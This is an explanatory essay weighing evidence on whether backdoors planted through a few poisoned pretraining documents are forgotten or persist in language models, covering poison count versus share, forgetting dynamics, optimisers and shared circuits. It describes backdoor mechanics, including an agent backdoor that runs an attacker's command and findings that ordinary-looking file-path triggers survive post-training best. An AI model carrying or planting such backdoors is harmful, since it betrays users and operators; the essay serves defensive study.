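# Whether rare backdoors in training data are forgotten by language models

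## What a backdoor is and what the two sides dispute

A backdoor in a language model is a learned link between a trigger, which is some string or feature of the input, and a response the model would not otherwise give. Without the trigger, the model behaves as usual. A backdoor can enter through the training data, because developers train large language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish a text that teaches the link (a poisoned document). Poisoned documents would normally be a tiny part of the training data. Some people infer that a model will never learn such a rare pattern, or will soon forget it, and that rare backdoors therefore do little harm. Several experiments since 2024 are evidence against this view.

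Suppose a language model continues English text in English unless the text contains a certain nonsense phrase of three Latin-looking words, in which case it continues in German. The phrase is the trigger, and the German text is the triggered response. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied this harmless backdoor partly because it is easy to check whether the output is in German. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a French-English model family whose developers planted similar language switches in models they released, so that other researchers could examine them. An attacker would want a more harmful response. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine.

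### How training could teach or erase the link

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In training, the loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 6.9 for a probability of 0.001. When a model that has not learned the German backdoor processes a poisoned document, the loss is high on the first German word after the phrase. It is much lower on later German words, because a competent model gives German words a higher probability once the text has switched to German.

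The model then changes its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the loss smaller. The gradient gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew. One gradient step moves all the weights a little way downhill:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how far each step goes. Most real training also scales the step for each weight by the history of its gradients. Each step uses the average gradient over a batch of texts rather than the gradient from a single document. For example, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) used a learning rate of 0.00003 and batches of 1,024 sequences with 4,096 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens per step.

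At that batch size, training on a corpus of 260 billion tokens takes about 62,000 steps. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the corpus, roughly one step in 250 includes one of them, and a document of 1,680 tokens makes up about 0.04% of its batch. The remaining steps train only on clean text, and much of the dispute is about how they affect the link.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches the model to predict the next token on a large corpus. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent, usually in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model keeps learning to predict tokens, but from chosen examples of good behaviour, such as a request followed by a helpful reply. Preference training takes two replies to the same request and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning,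 the model writes its own attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the model never produces a backdoor's output during reinforcement learning, that output never gets a score, so this stage has no direct way to penalise it.

Hu and colleagues ran all of these stages in order. They pretrained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (weights), on 100 billion tokens of web text that included a small amount of poisoned text. They then used supervised fine-tuning on instructions, reasoning and command-line work, preference training on safety data, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks with checkable answers. All the post-training data was clean, so any backdoor in the finished agent had to come from pretraining.

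### Poison count and poison share

There are two ways to say how much poison a corpus holds. The poison count is the number of poisoned documents. The poison share is poisoned text as a fraction of all training text. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters and read 20 tokens per parameter, 260 billion in all. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. With 250 of them:

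250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, was trained on about 12 billion tokens, the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The same 250 documents make up 0.0035% of that corpus, a share about 22 times larger.

Earlier pretraining experiments typically poisoned 0.1% of the training data. At that fixed share, the small corpus would contain about 7,100 poisoned documents of the same length, and the large one about 155,000. If the share decides whether a backdoor takes hold, any additional clean text offers some protection and the biggest models are the safest, but if the count decides it, more clean text offers no protection. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, points out that writing 250 documents is trivial compared with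 writing millions.

### How researchers measure a backdoor

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the fraction of triggered tests in which the triggered response appears. Bouger and colleagues took 1,000 web texts that they had not used in training, added the trigger to each, and had the model continue each text once for 25 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. For the German backdoor, a program that identifies languages checked the language of each continuation. Hu and colleagues drew 32 outputs per prompt and counted a success if at least one contained the malicious command. They reasoned that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

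Attack success rates can be compared only if they use the same number of draws per prompt. Suppose the triggered response has a 5% chance of appearing in each independent draw. With one draw per prompt, the attack success rate is 5%. With 32 draws, the chance that at least one contains the response is 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%, for the same model. When the triggered response is gibberish, Souly and colleagues instead compare perplexity with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is high for text to which a normal language model would assign low probability.

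A high attack success rate isn't enough to establish a backdoor, because a model that always answered in German would score 100% without having one. So Souly and colleagues also report clean accuracy, which they measure as the percentage of outputs that stay in English when the trigger is absent. Other researchers use the term for how well a model does its ordinary task. For example, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to answer questions about capital cities, and clean accuracy there is the fraction of untriggered questions they get right, about 0.88.

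A backdoored model sometimes gives the planted response even when the trigger is absent. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) poisoned a separate model for each of a range of triggers, and some of those models did this often.

Near-trigger accuracy is a stricter check than clean accuracy. The tester inserts a phrase similar but not identical to the trigger and measures how often the model correctly continues in English. When Souly and colleagues gave a partly trained model several batches of only poisoned examples, its clean accuracy did not fall, but its near-trigger accuracy dropped somewhat because the model had learned to react to similar phrases too. Near-trigger accuracy returned to nearly 1 during later clean training.

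Another control is to give the triggered prompts to a model trained without poisoned data, which shows whether the response would have appeared anyway. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the unpoisoned models never produced the malicious command. Their poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was missing.

### The forgetting argument, in five claims

The view that rare backdoors fade away has to be pieced together from several sources, some of which mention part of it only to dispute it. It consists of five claims.

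One view is that the model never learns the pattern, because a handful of poisoned documents in a vast corpus produces gradient steps too few and too scattered to link the trigger to the response. This claim usually appears as an assumption that an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the data. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers had expected attackers to need a specific percentage of the data, which for larger models would mean millions of documents. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the matching expectation that extra clean examples will weaken the poison, or at least not strengthen it. There is some lower limit, since 100 poisoned documents failed in the same experiment in which 250 succeeded.

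One side holds that the model learns the backdoor and then overwrites it. Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on something else, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting, and pretraining includes a great deal of other data. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that continued clean training "may eventually remove backdoors in certain settings". "Remove" could mean either erasure or suppression. In erasure, the model loses the link between trigger and response, so restoring the backdoor would be no easier than teaching it afresh. In suppression, the triggered response stops appearing but the link remains in the weights. A falling attack success rate is consistent with both.

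One disputed claim is that post-training removes backdoors. Unlike further training on clean text, post-training directly targets how the model responds to requests, and Anthropic lists making an attack survive it among the difficulties that attackers still face. But the claim can't hold for every backdoor. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data with four kinds of attack, and three of them measurably persisted through supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

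Sampling can hide a backdoor that a model has kept. A model writes by drawing tokens according to their probabilities, often at settings that favour the most likely ones, so an improbable response will seldom appear even if the model still links it to the trigger. This follows from how text generation works in general, not from research on backdoors. The point is easy to misapply, because only the probability of the response given the trigger matters for the attack. German may be extremely rare across everything a model writes, because the trigger is rare, and still be almost certain once the trigger appears.

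Developers also train models on text that earlier models wrote, and one side argues that the backdoor does not pass to these later models. If nobody includes the trigger in the prompts for that text, the backdoor's German output never appears in it, and the new model seems to have nothing to learn the backdoor from. However, *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that image classifiers inherited backdoors when they learned to imitate a poisoned model on ordinary pictures. This result may not hold for text.

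Except for the first two, these claims can be true or false independently. A model might learn the German switch easily, keep it through all of pretraining and lose it in the first hour of fine-tuning. Or it might keep the switch to the end of training but act on it only once in a thousand samples. The first two claims conflict when they are about the same backdoor, since a model cannot overwrite what it never learned, but each can be right about different backdoors.

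The burden of proof is therefore heavier for those who say a backdoor is dangerous. A backdoor is harmless in a given model if any one of the first four claims holds fully, so an experimenter has to refute all four in the same model to show danger, and most experiments test only one or two. Of these four, the sampling claim is the least reassuring, because even if it is true, the link is still in the weights and safety depends on how people happen to use the model. The claim about later models concerns only the safety of those models, not of the one that already has the backdoor.

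The two sides' claims about learning and overwriting reflect a disagreement about what clean text does to a backdoor. The attack in *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, depended on the share of training data that was poisoned, whereas Souly and colleagues had found that the number of poisoned documents mattered. A commenter on the post suggested that the results differed because the post's attack was meant to shift the model's behaviour broadly, while the other was tied to a rare trigger phrase. Clean text regularly contradicts a broad shift, but an ordinary English document without the trigger phrase contains no evidence about what should follow it. Training on such a document can weaken the German switch only indirectly, by changing weights that the switch also uses.

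Clean text can even help create a backdoor. In small fine-tuned models, Clarke and colleagues found cases in which poisoned examples had little effect alone but produced a backdoor when clean, contrasting examples were added. Their explanation is that when every training example contains the trigger, nothing in the data links the odd behaviour to the trigger in particular, whereas adding examples without the trigger provides the contrast needed to link them.

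## The case that rare patterns are forgotten

A language model stores everything it learns in one set of weights. A poisoned document changes those weights slightly, and then hundreds of training steps on ordinary text change them again. If the later changes partly undo the earlier one, a rare enough backdoor weakens between poisoned documents as much as each document strengthens it, however long training lasts. Most of the evidence for this comes from research on facts and rare words. Facts are a fair comparison because a fact, like a backdoor, links a piece of text to what should follow it.

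### Interference between old and new learning

Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since at least 1989. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) demonstrated it by training a small transformer with 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing their digits, sorting the digits, and adding modulo 1,000. The model's accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. When they mixed examples of the earlier tasks into the later training, the forgetting disappeared.

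Researchers call this remedy replay, and it helps explain why rare patterns should be the ones forgotten. Pretraining replays common patterns constantly, since every batch contains English grammar and well-known facts, but it replays a backdoor only when a poisoned document appears in a batch. In a run of 62,000 steps, the model trains on grammar 62,000 times and on a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents about 250 times.

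How much one piece of learning disturbs another depends on how much they have in common. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, work this out for a simple network that stores each fact as a key, a vector standing for the subject, linked to an answer. A gradient step on some new facts moves the network's internal representation of an old fact by

movement = −(average over the new facts of key overlap × error)

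where the error is the gradient of the new fact's loss. If the keys have no overlap, the old fact stays where it was. A defender of the forgetting argument can reply that some overlap is hard to avoid in practice. The text around a trigger is usually ordinary English, and the model reads even an invented word as a string of familiar pieces.

Palit and colleagues' experiments also show that forgetting is easy to overestimate. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, then on new biographies whose answers overlapped with those of only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered although those biographies never reappeared, and then declined slowly. During the collapse, all the old representations shifted together, which favoured the new answers but left the old facts largely intact. Only the slow decline was a real loss. When the new answers overlapped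 with both old sets, recall of both declined from the start. Interference does therefore erase facts, but a sudden drop in recall is weak evidence of erasure.

### How facts fade during pretraining

To observe forgetting during pretraining, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed training OLMo, a family of open models, at 1 and 7 billion parameters. They added 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Forty passages appeared ten times word for word, 100 training steps apart, forty appeared ten times in different wordings, and forty appeared once. The researchers tracked the log-probability the model assigned to the correct ending of test sentences about each passage.

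Each exposure raised the log-probability within a few steps, which then fell until the next exposure. After the last exposure, the share of the gain that remained fell by a roughly constant amount for every tenfold increase in steps. For the 7-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining, that amount was about 25 percentage points for sentences repeated word for word and 21 for sentences from the reworded passages.

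If the line continues, the word-for-word gain is gone after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps at OLMo's batch size. Chang and colleagues infer that a model can't learn a fact whose appearances are further apart than this "learnability threshold", because each gain disappears before the fact appears again. With batches one-sixteenth the size, the line reached zero after about 3 billion tokens.

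This is probably the most useful result for the forgetting side, but its figure of 105 billion tokens is an extrapolation. The researchers followed the decline for only about 1,500 steps, and the figure is roughly 17 times beyond what they measured. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' largest corpus appeared about once per billion tokens, far more often than once per 105 billion. They would be that far apart only in a corpus of about 26 trillion tokens.

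Later, in *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues tested dilution directly by inserting the same book passages, biographies and test questions, with up to 256 copies of each, into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. At the same number of copies, models trained on the larger corpus had generally memorised less, as the forgetting argument predicts. In separate runs with 1-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens, the researchers inserted the texts during only part of training. A model given the texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end, whereas one given them only in the last quarter had memorised more than one given them throughout.

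These findings fit together fairly well. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, Chang and colleagues' line reaches zero after about 40 billion tokens, and the *Hubble* models trained on another 75 billion tokens after the first quarter. If an attacker's documents all appear early in training, the model may therefore forget the backdoor before training ends.

But dilution slowed memorisation without preventing it. The 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* models memorised text after fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter ones. With 16 copies of a biography in the 100-billion-token corpus, far fewer than 250, the larger model could fill in a missing personal detail with close to 100% accuracy when given the rest of the biography.

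Rare facts also did badly in experiments on continued pretraining. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that when existing models were trained on new documents, gains on rarely mentioned entities were small and short-lived, and no model ever learned some of those entities. *LMEnt* (2025), which followed a 1-billion-parameter model through pretraining, concludes that when a fact first appears may matter as well as how often it appears.

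### A model of spacing

A toy model shows how fading could stop a backdoor from ever forming. Suppose each poisoned document adds 0.3 to the log-probability of the triggered response, and the gain then halves every 10,000 steps. If the documents come s steps apart, the gain left from one exposure when the next arrives is a fraction 2^(−s/10,000) of what it was. Adding up the new gain and everything left from earlier exposures gives a ceiling:

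highest gain = 0.3 ÷ (1 − 2^(−s/10,000))

When exposures are 1,000 steps apart, 93.3% of the gain survives each gap, and the total builds up to about 4.5. At 50,000 steps apart, the total never passes about 0.31, because the model forgets all but 3.1% of the gain before the next poisoned document. The total is therefore about the same after a thousand exposures as after two.

The table applies this to 250 evenly spaced poisoned documents and 4.2 million tokens per step. The last column assumes that the response initially had a probability of 0.001 after the trigger.

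| Steps between exposures | Training steps | Corpus size | Highest gain | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 1 trillion tokens | 4.5 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 million | 10 trillion tokens | 0.60 | 0.0018 |
| 50,000 | 12.5 million | 52 trillion tokens | 0.31 | 0.0014 |

A fixed number of poisoned documents has less effect as the corpus grows. When the gaps between them are short compared with 10,000 steps, the ceiling is close to 4,300 divided by the gap, so doubling the length of training doubles the gap and halves the gain. Doubling the number of poisoned documents as well would restore it. Once training has lasted several half-lives, the outcome depends on the share of documents that are poisoned and hardly at all on their number.

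Developers can also train on a larger corpus by using larger batches instead of more steps. The gaps between exposures then stay the same, but each poisoned document makes up less of its batch, so the gain per exposure should be smaller than 0.3.

Corpora of this size are realistic. Meta trained its open Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, according to Wei and colleagues. But with the same numbers, the toy model predicts that 250 documents would easily succeed in a corpus of 260 billion tokens. The documents would be about 250 steps apart, and the ceiling on the gain would be about 17, while a gain of 6.9 is enough to raise a probability of 0.001 to certainty. So the toy model isn't refuted by the fact that Souly and colleagues' attack succeeded at that size. A test would need much wider gaps, or a measurement of how fast the gain actually fades.

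The whole argument assumes that ordinary text wears away the gain at a fixed rate, with every clean batch removing the same fraction of what is left, even if nothing in the batch resembles the trigger. Measurements on facts suggest that the rate is not fixed. In Chang and colleagues' data, forgetting slows down, with as much of the gain lost between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100.

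*Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) gave partly trained models one special batch and then resumed normal training. The models' memory of the batch fell to a baseline that was higher for larger models and slightly higher when the batch had appeared more often.

Even a small permanent remainder would change the prediction. Suppose a tenth of each gain, or 0.03, never fades. After 250 exposures the remainders add up to 7.5, whether the exposures were 1,000 steps apart or 50,000. That is enough to make the response nearly certain, so only the number of poisoned examples matters. The dispute over corpus size is therefore largely about the tail of the forgetting curve, where there are the fewest measurements.

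### Rare tokens and the optimiser

The figure of 0.3 stands for how much a model learns from one exposure, and that depends partly on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent is slow to learn anything rare. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, explain this with a deliberately simple problem in which each token has its own weight and an ideal weight of zero. If a token makes up a fraction π of the data and the learning rate is α, the fraction of the initial error that remains after t steps is

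(1 − απ)^t

With a learning rate of 1, a token that makes up 1% of the data has 0.004% of its error left after 1,000 steps, while a token that makes up one part in a million still has 99.9%. Raising the learning rate enough to help the rare token would make training unstable for the most frequent ones.

Adam, the optimiser that most developers of language models have used, divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so a weight with small gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients. Sign descent takes this to the extreme. It uses only the sign of the gradient, so every weight moves the same distance at each step. For a slightly more realistic problem, Kunstner and colleagues proved that the loss on a token falls in proportion to 1/(πt) under gradient descent, but exponentially under sign descent, at a rate that doesn't depend on how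 rare the token is.

They saw the same contrast in a real model, GPT-2 Small, which they trained on Wikipedia articles. They sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, whereas Adam made progress on all of them. This part of the forgetting argument therefore holds for plain gradient descent but mostly fails for the way developers train large models.

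Even with gradient descent, rarity does not slow learning in the same way if the inputs have almost nothing in common, because the network learns each one independently. A distinctive nonsense trigger may come close to meeting this condition.

Researchers have since questioned how much rare tokens explain Adam's advantage over stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on batches. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) finds that uneven token frequencies do not consistently produce the gap, and that their effect depends on the architecture and training settings. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) cites evidence that carefully tuned SGD can perform about as well as Adam when batches are small. Neither result supports the claim that models trained with Adam fail to learn rare tokens.

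A more recent finding does give the forgetting side something. According to Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, Adam and similar optimisers push the probability of a rare token below its true frequency. When the token appears, its gradient is large, so the optimiser divides the upward update by a large number. During the long wait for the next appearance, the gradients are small and point downwards, and the optimiser divides them by smaller and smaller numbers. For RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, and a token that appears at regular intervals, the probability settles at this fraction of the true frequency:

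κ ÷ (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

Here κ is the number of steps between appearances times 1 − β₂, and β₂ is a setting that controls how slowly the running average changes. At a common setting of 0.95, a token that appears every 20 steps has κ = 1 and ends up at 77% of its true frequency. One that appears every 200 steps has κ = 10 and ends up at 3.4%. In Kar's simulations, random intervals between appearances made the bias worse when κ was large. Plain SGD is the slowest optimiser to learn rare tokens, but it doesn't have this bias and eventually gets their frequency right.

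The formula describes how often the model predicts a token overall, whereas a backdoor depends on the probability of a response after the trigger. The high κ of 12.5 for a poisoned document every 250 steps therefore doesn't establish that the backdoor would be forgotten. German words may well appear in ordinary text too. The bias needs a steady downward push between appearances, and clean text provides that push only for weights that it also uses. As in the spacing model, forgetting depends on whether ordinary text acts on the weights that hold the link between trigger and response.

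Newer optimisers may weaken this part of the argument further. Muon makes the update to each weight matrix equally strong in all the directions that the gradient covers, so frequent facts dominate less. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Muon and Adam on a task with a few common facts and many rare ones. Both learned the common facts well, but Muon did better on the rare ones. If that carries over to poisoned documents, a model will learn more from each one under Muon than under Adam.

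### Competition for capacity

A model might also fail to learn a rare pattern because its limited capacity is better used for something else. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people, each with five facts such as a birth date and an employer. A model with 70 million parameters could recall almost none of the facts when biographies made up 25% of the data or less. Recall began to climb steadily only above about 30%. They extended one run, with 20% biographies, to 512 billion tokens, and recall was still near zero even though each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

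So repetition does not guarantee learning. Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. It reduces its total loss the most by storing whatever saves the most loss per bit of capacity. The saving from a fact is proportional to the fact's frequency in the data. The saving from one more bit of information about web text shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already captured the most useful regularities. A small model therefore does best to spend everything on web text, and only a larger one has reason to store the fact. The lowest frequency at which a fact is worth storing follows

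threshold frequency ∝ 1 ÷ (model size)^(α + 1)

where α describes how fast the loss on web text falls as models grow. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.28, and experiments with biographies gave 1.15. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are 14 times rarer.

Oddly, removing data can help a model recall what remains. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing from a set of 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers kept only 56% of the biographies, so that each one appeared more often, recall rose to about 40%. Recall depends on how often each separate fact appears. This favours an attacker, because the poisoned documents all repeat a single link, whereas the biographies in the 320,000-person set contain 1.6 million different facts.

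Marek and colleagues found that language models forget more when their capacity is full, and they put that capacity at 2 to 4 bits per parameter for a modern model. They compared models trained on 20 tokens per parameter with a tiny model trained on 17,000 per parameter, which was close to full. The models with spare capacity could improve their Spanish without losing English, provided that training also penalised changes to their earlier predictions. The nearly full model could not improve in one language without getting worse in the other.

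Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, offers a different reason for a threshold. Some abilities require several parts of a network to work together, and having all but one brings little benefit. An incomplete set of parts drifts back between useful examples. In experiments on small models, the ability appeared in all ten runs with enough relevant text in each batch and in none of the twelve runs with too little. If backdoors form this way, training longer on the same share of poisoned data would not help the attacker. However, the theory depends on an unproved mathematical assumption, and the evidence comes only from models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

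Gu and colleagues' formula implies that the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor falls slightly as models grow, provided the corpus grows in proportion. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the frequency of 250 documents is inversely proportional to model size, but the threshold frequency falls slightly faster.

The 70-million-parameter model started to learn when each biography appeared about once per 114 million tokens. By a rough calculation from the measured exponent, the threshold would be one appearance per 1.4 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters, and one per 47 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion. In the corpora that Souly and colleagues used, those rates come to about nine documents for the 600-million-parameter model and about six for the 13-billion-parameter model.

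These numbers are surely too low, since 100 poisoned documents failed in the real experiment. The formula describes a model that has trained for as long as necessary, and it leaves out how many times a model must see a pattern to learn it. Still, it suggests that limited capacity was not why the 100 documents failed.

The result changes if the corpus grows and the model doesn't. Some developers train small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. At 20,000 tokens per parameter, the 600-million-parameter model would train on 12 trillion tokens, and the same calculation gives a threshold of about 9,000 poisoned documents, so an attacker's 250 would be far too few. The capacity argument is therefore strongest for small models trained on enormous amounts of text, which Souly and colleagues' main comparison, at 20 tokens per parameter, did not test.

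## The case that rare patterns persist

The trigger phrase is rare in the 260-billion-token corpus, which contains 250 poisoned documents, but German text always follows it. A model that has learned this corpus well should give German a probability close to 1 after the phrase, just as it should be able to complete a line from an obscure poem.

The training loss gives the model no reason to do otherwise, because it adds up over contexts:

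total loss = sum over contexts of (frequency of the context × loss in that context)

If the model can tell the contexts apart, it can improve its prediction after the trigger phrase without making its other predictions worse. The best prediction after the phrase is then the same whether the phrase makes up a thousandth of the corpus or a billionth. Rarity does reduce how much the model gains by learning what follows the phrase, so limited capacity can prevent it from learning a rare fact. But only documents in which English follows the phrase are evidence against the backdoor, and there would have to be as many of them as poisoned documents to lower the best probability for the backdoor response to a half.

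The argument so far covers only which predictions minimise the loss. Training reduces the loss in steps, and a step on one text can disturb weights that matter for another. The case for persistence therefore also needs an estimate of that damage.

### What a clean step does to the triggered response

Suppose, to keep the algebra short, that the model gives the triggered response a single score, and that a higher score means a higher probability. Call the gradient of this score g_trigger for an input with the trigger and g_clean for a clean text. A gradient step on the clean text makes this change:

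change in weights = −learning rate × error × g_clean

The error is the probability the model gave the response on the clean text, minus 1 if the response appeared there or minus 0 if it didn't. To find the effect on a triggered input, multiply each weight's change by that weight's effect on the triggered score, and add up the products:

change in triggered score ≈ g_trigger · (change in weights)

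Combining the two equations gives:

change in triggered score ≈ −learning rate × (g_trigger · g_clean) × error

The product in brackets measures the similarity between the two inputs. It is large when the same weights drive the score on both inputs, and zero when no weight affects both scores. Palit and colleagues' formula for a simple fact-storing network has the same form.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the full version, in which the model scores every possible output, the similarity is a matrix, and another factor converts changes in score into changes in log-probability. The approximation omits terms proportional to the square of the learning rate, which are negligible for one small step but may matter over a long training run.

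The formula does not include the poison share. With a learning rate of 0.0001, an error of 0.01 and a similarity of 100, each clean step lowers the triggered score by 0.0001, or by 1 over 10,000 steps if nothing else changes. With a similarity of 1, the same 10,000 steps lower it by only 0.01.

The size of the model's error matters as much as the similarity. A competent model already predicts that English text will stay in English, so its error on German words there is tiny. But it never predicts ordinary text perfectly, and its larger errors on other words keep changing any shared weights.

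Ren illustrates the role of similarity with a classifier of handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a 4, the classifier assigned a higher probability to "4" for an image of a 9, which looks similar. Its prediction for an image of a 0 hardly changed.

The formula applies over thousands of steps only if the similarities stay roughly the same. In Ren's digit experiment, the ranking of which digits most affected which others was fairly stable after the first 30 or so passes through the data. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that similarities in language models changed in size during fine-tuning but kept much the same directions. They are less stable early in pretraining, when the network is still forming its internal features. The formula therefore probably predicts what happens to a backdoor better in fine-tuning than in the first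 few thousand steps of pretraining.

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, proved a related result for whole tasks learned in sequence. They treated the network as linear in its weights, which is accurate for extremely wide networks. Their upper limit on how far the old predictions move (measured as a squared distance) is proportional to

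sum over later tasks of cos²(angle between the tasks) × (error on the later task)²

A later task at an angle of 60 degrees causes a quarter as much forgetting as a fully aligned one, and a task at 90 degrees causes none. A task the model already performs perfectly also causes no forgetting, whatever the angle.

Two complications apply to large language models. Adam rescales the change to each weight, so effects that cancel under plain gradient descent may not cancel under Adam. Preference training can also affect responses it does not target. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) uses the same decomposition to explain why one common form of preference training, if run for too long, makes even the desired responses less likely.

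### A weight that clean text never uses

A backdoor is most likely to persist when its trigger has no overlap with clean text. For example, a weight might multiply a feature that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. On clean text the feature is 0, so the weight's gradient is also 0, however large the model's errors are.

The weight still shrinks, because developers usually train with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step:

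new weight = old weight × (1 − learning rate × decay)

With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the weight loses one part in 100,000 per step. About 90% of it remains after 10,000 steps and 37% after 100,000. Its half-life is about 69,000 steps, compared with the 10,000 assumed in the spacing model.

The output changes less evenly. Suppose the response has log-odds of −7 without the trigger (a probability of about 0.001), and the weight adds 12 to the log-odds when the trigger is present.

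| Clean steps | Weight remaining | Probability of the response after the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.98 |
| 62,000 | 54% | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.07 |

After 10,000 steps, nobody would notice a difference. After 100,000, a tester who sampled one output per prompt would see the response only 7% of the time. The tester might conclude that the model had nearly forgotten the backdoor, even though more than a third of the weight remained.

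These figures are based on a constant learning rate and no further poisoned documents. Developers generally lower the learning rate during training. If it fell steadily from 0.0001 to zero over the 100,000 steps, 61% of the weight would remain and the probability would be 0.57. If a poisoned document appeared every 250 steps, the weight would shrink by only 0.25% between documents, so decay alone would hardly slow the learning of the backdoor.

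### Triggers that use ordinary circuits

No real trigger is this isolated, since a model processes even a nonsense phrase with the same layers as any other text. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) measured some of this overlap in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They studied Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose planted triggers switch the output from English to French or German.

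They looked at attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. To find the heads that carry the trigger's effect, they gave the model English text with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely a French or German continuation became. To find the heads that normally control the output language, they did the same with trigger-free text, replacing a head's output on an English passage with its average output on passages in the other language.

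Three to six of the ten most influential heads in each group were the same, depending on the model and language. By chance there would rarely be even one. Disabling the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text, but had no clear effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models had been trained on so much French that it had become a default.

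The model detects the trigger much earlier, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through its layers. The early layers therefore seem to recognise the phrase, while later heads, which the model also needs for ordinary German, seem to change the output language.

This sharing can protect or expose the backdoor, depending on the part. Every German document in the clean data can change the later heads, but the same documents also keep those heads working, because any change that spoiled the model's German would raise the loss and training would reverse it. Clean German text therefore maintains half of the backdoor. However, nothing in the clean data trains the model to recognize the phrase, so the model seems most likely to forget that part.

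The two parts could also stop working together. If training changed the internal signal that makes the later heads produce German, ordinary German text would produce the new signal, but the trigger might still produce the old one. This is less likely the more closely the trigger's signal matches the ordinary one. For the most strongly shared head, Lasnier and colleagues compared the average output under the trigger with the average output in ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.80 across models and languages, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. At 0.80, a change to the ordinary signal would probably change the trigger's signal too, but at 0.13 it might well not. The researchers did not train the models further, so this remains untested, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way.

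Hu and colleagues found that stranger triggers produced less durable backdoors in their agents, the opposite of what should happen if low overlap were all that mattered. At 4 billion parameters and a poison share of 0.1%, a trigger made of ordinary-looking file paths had an attack success rate of 92.7% after all the clean post-training, while a string of rare characters had 10.5%, both with 32 draws per prompt.

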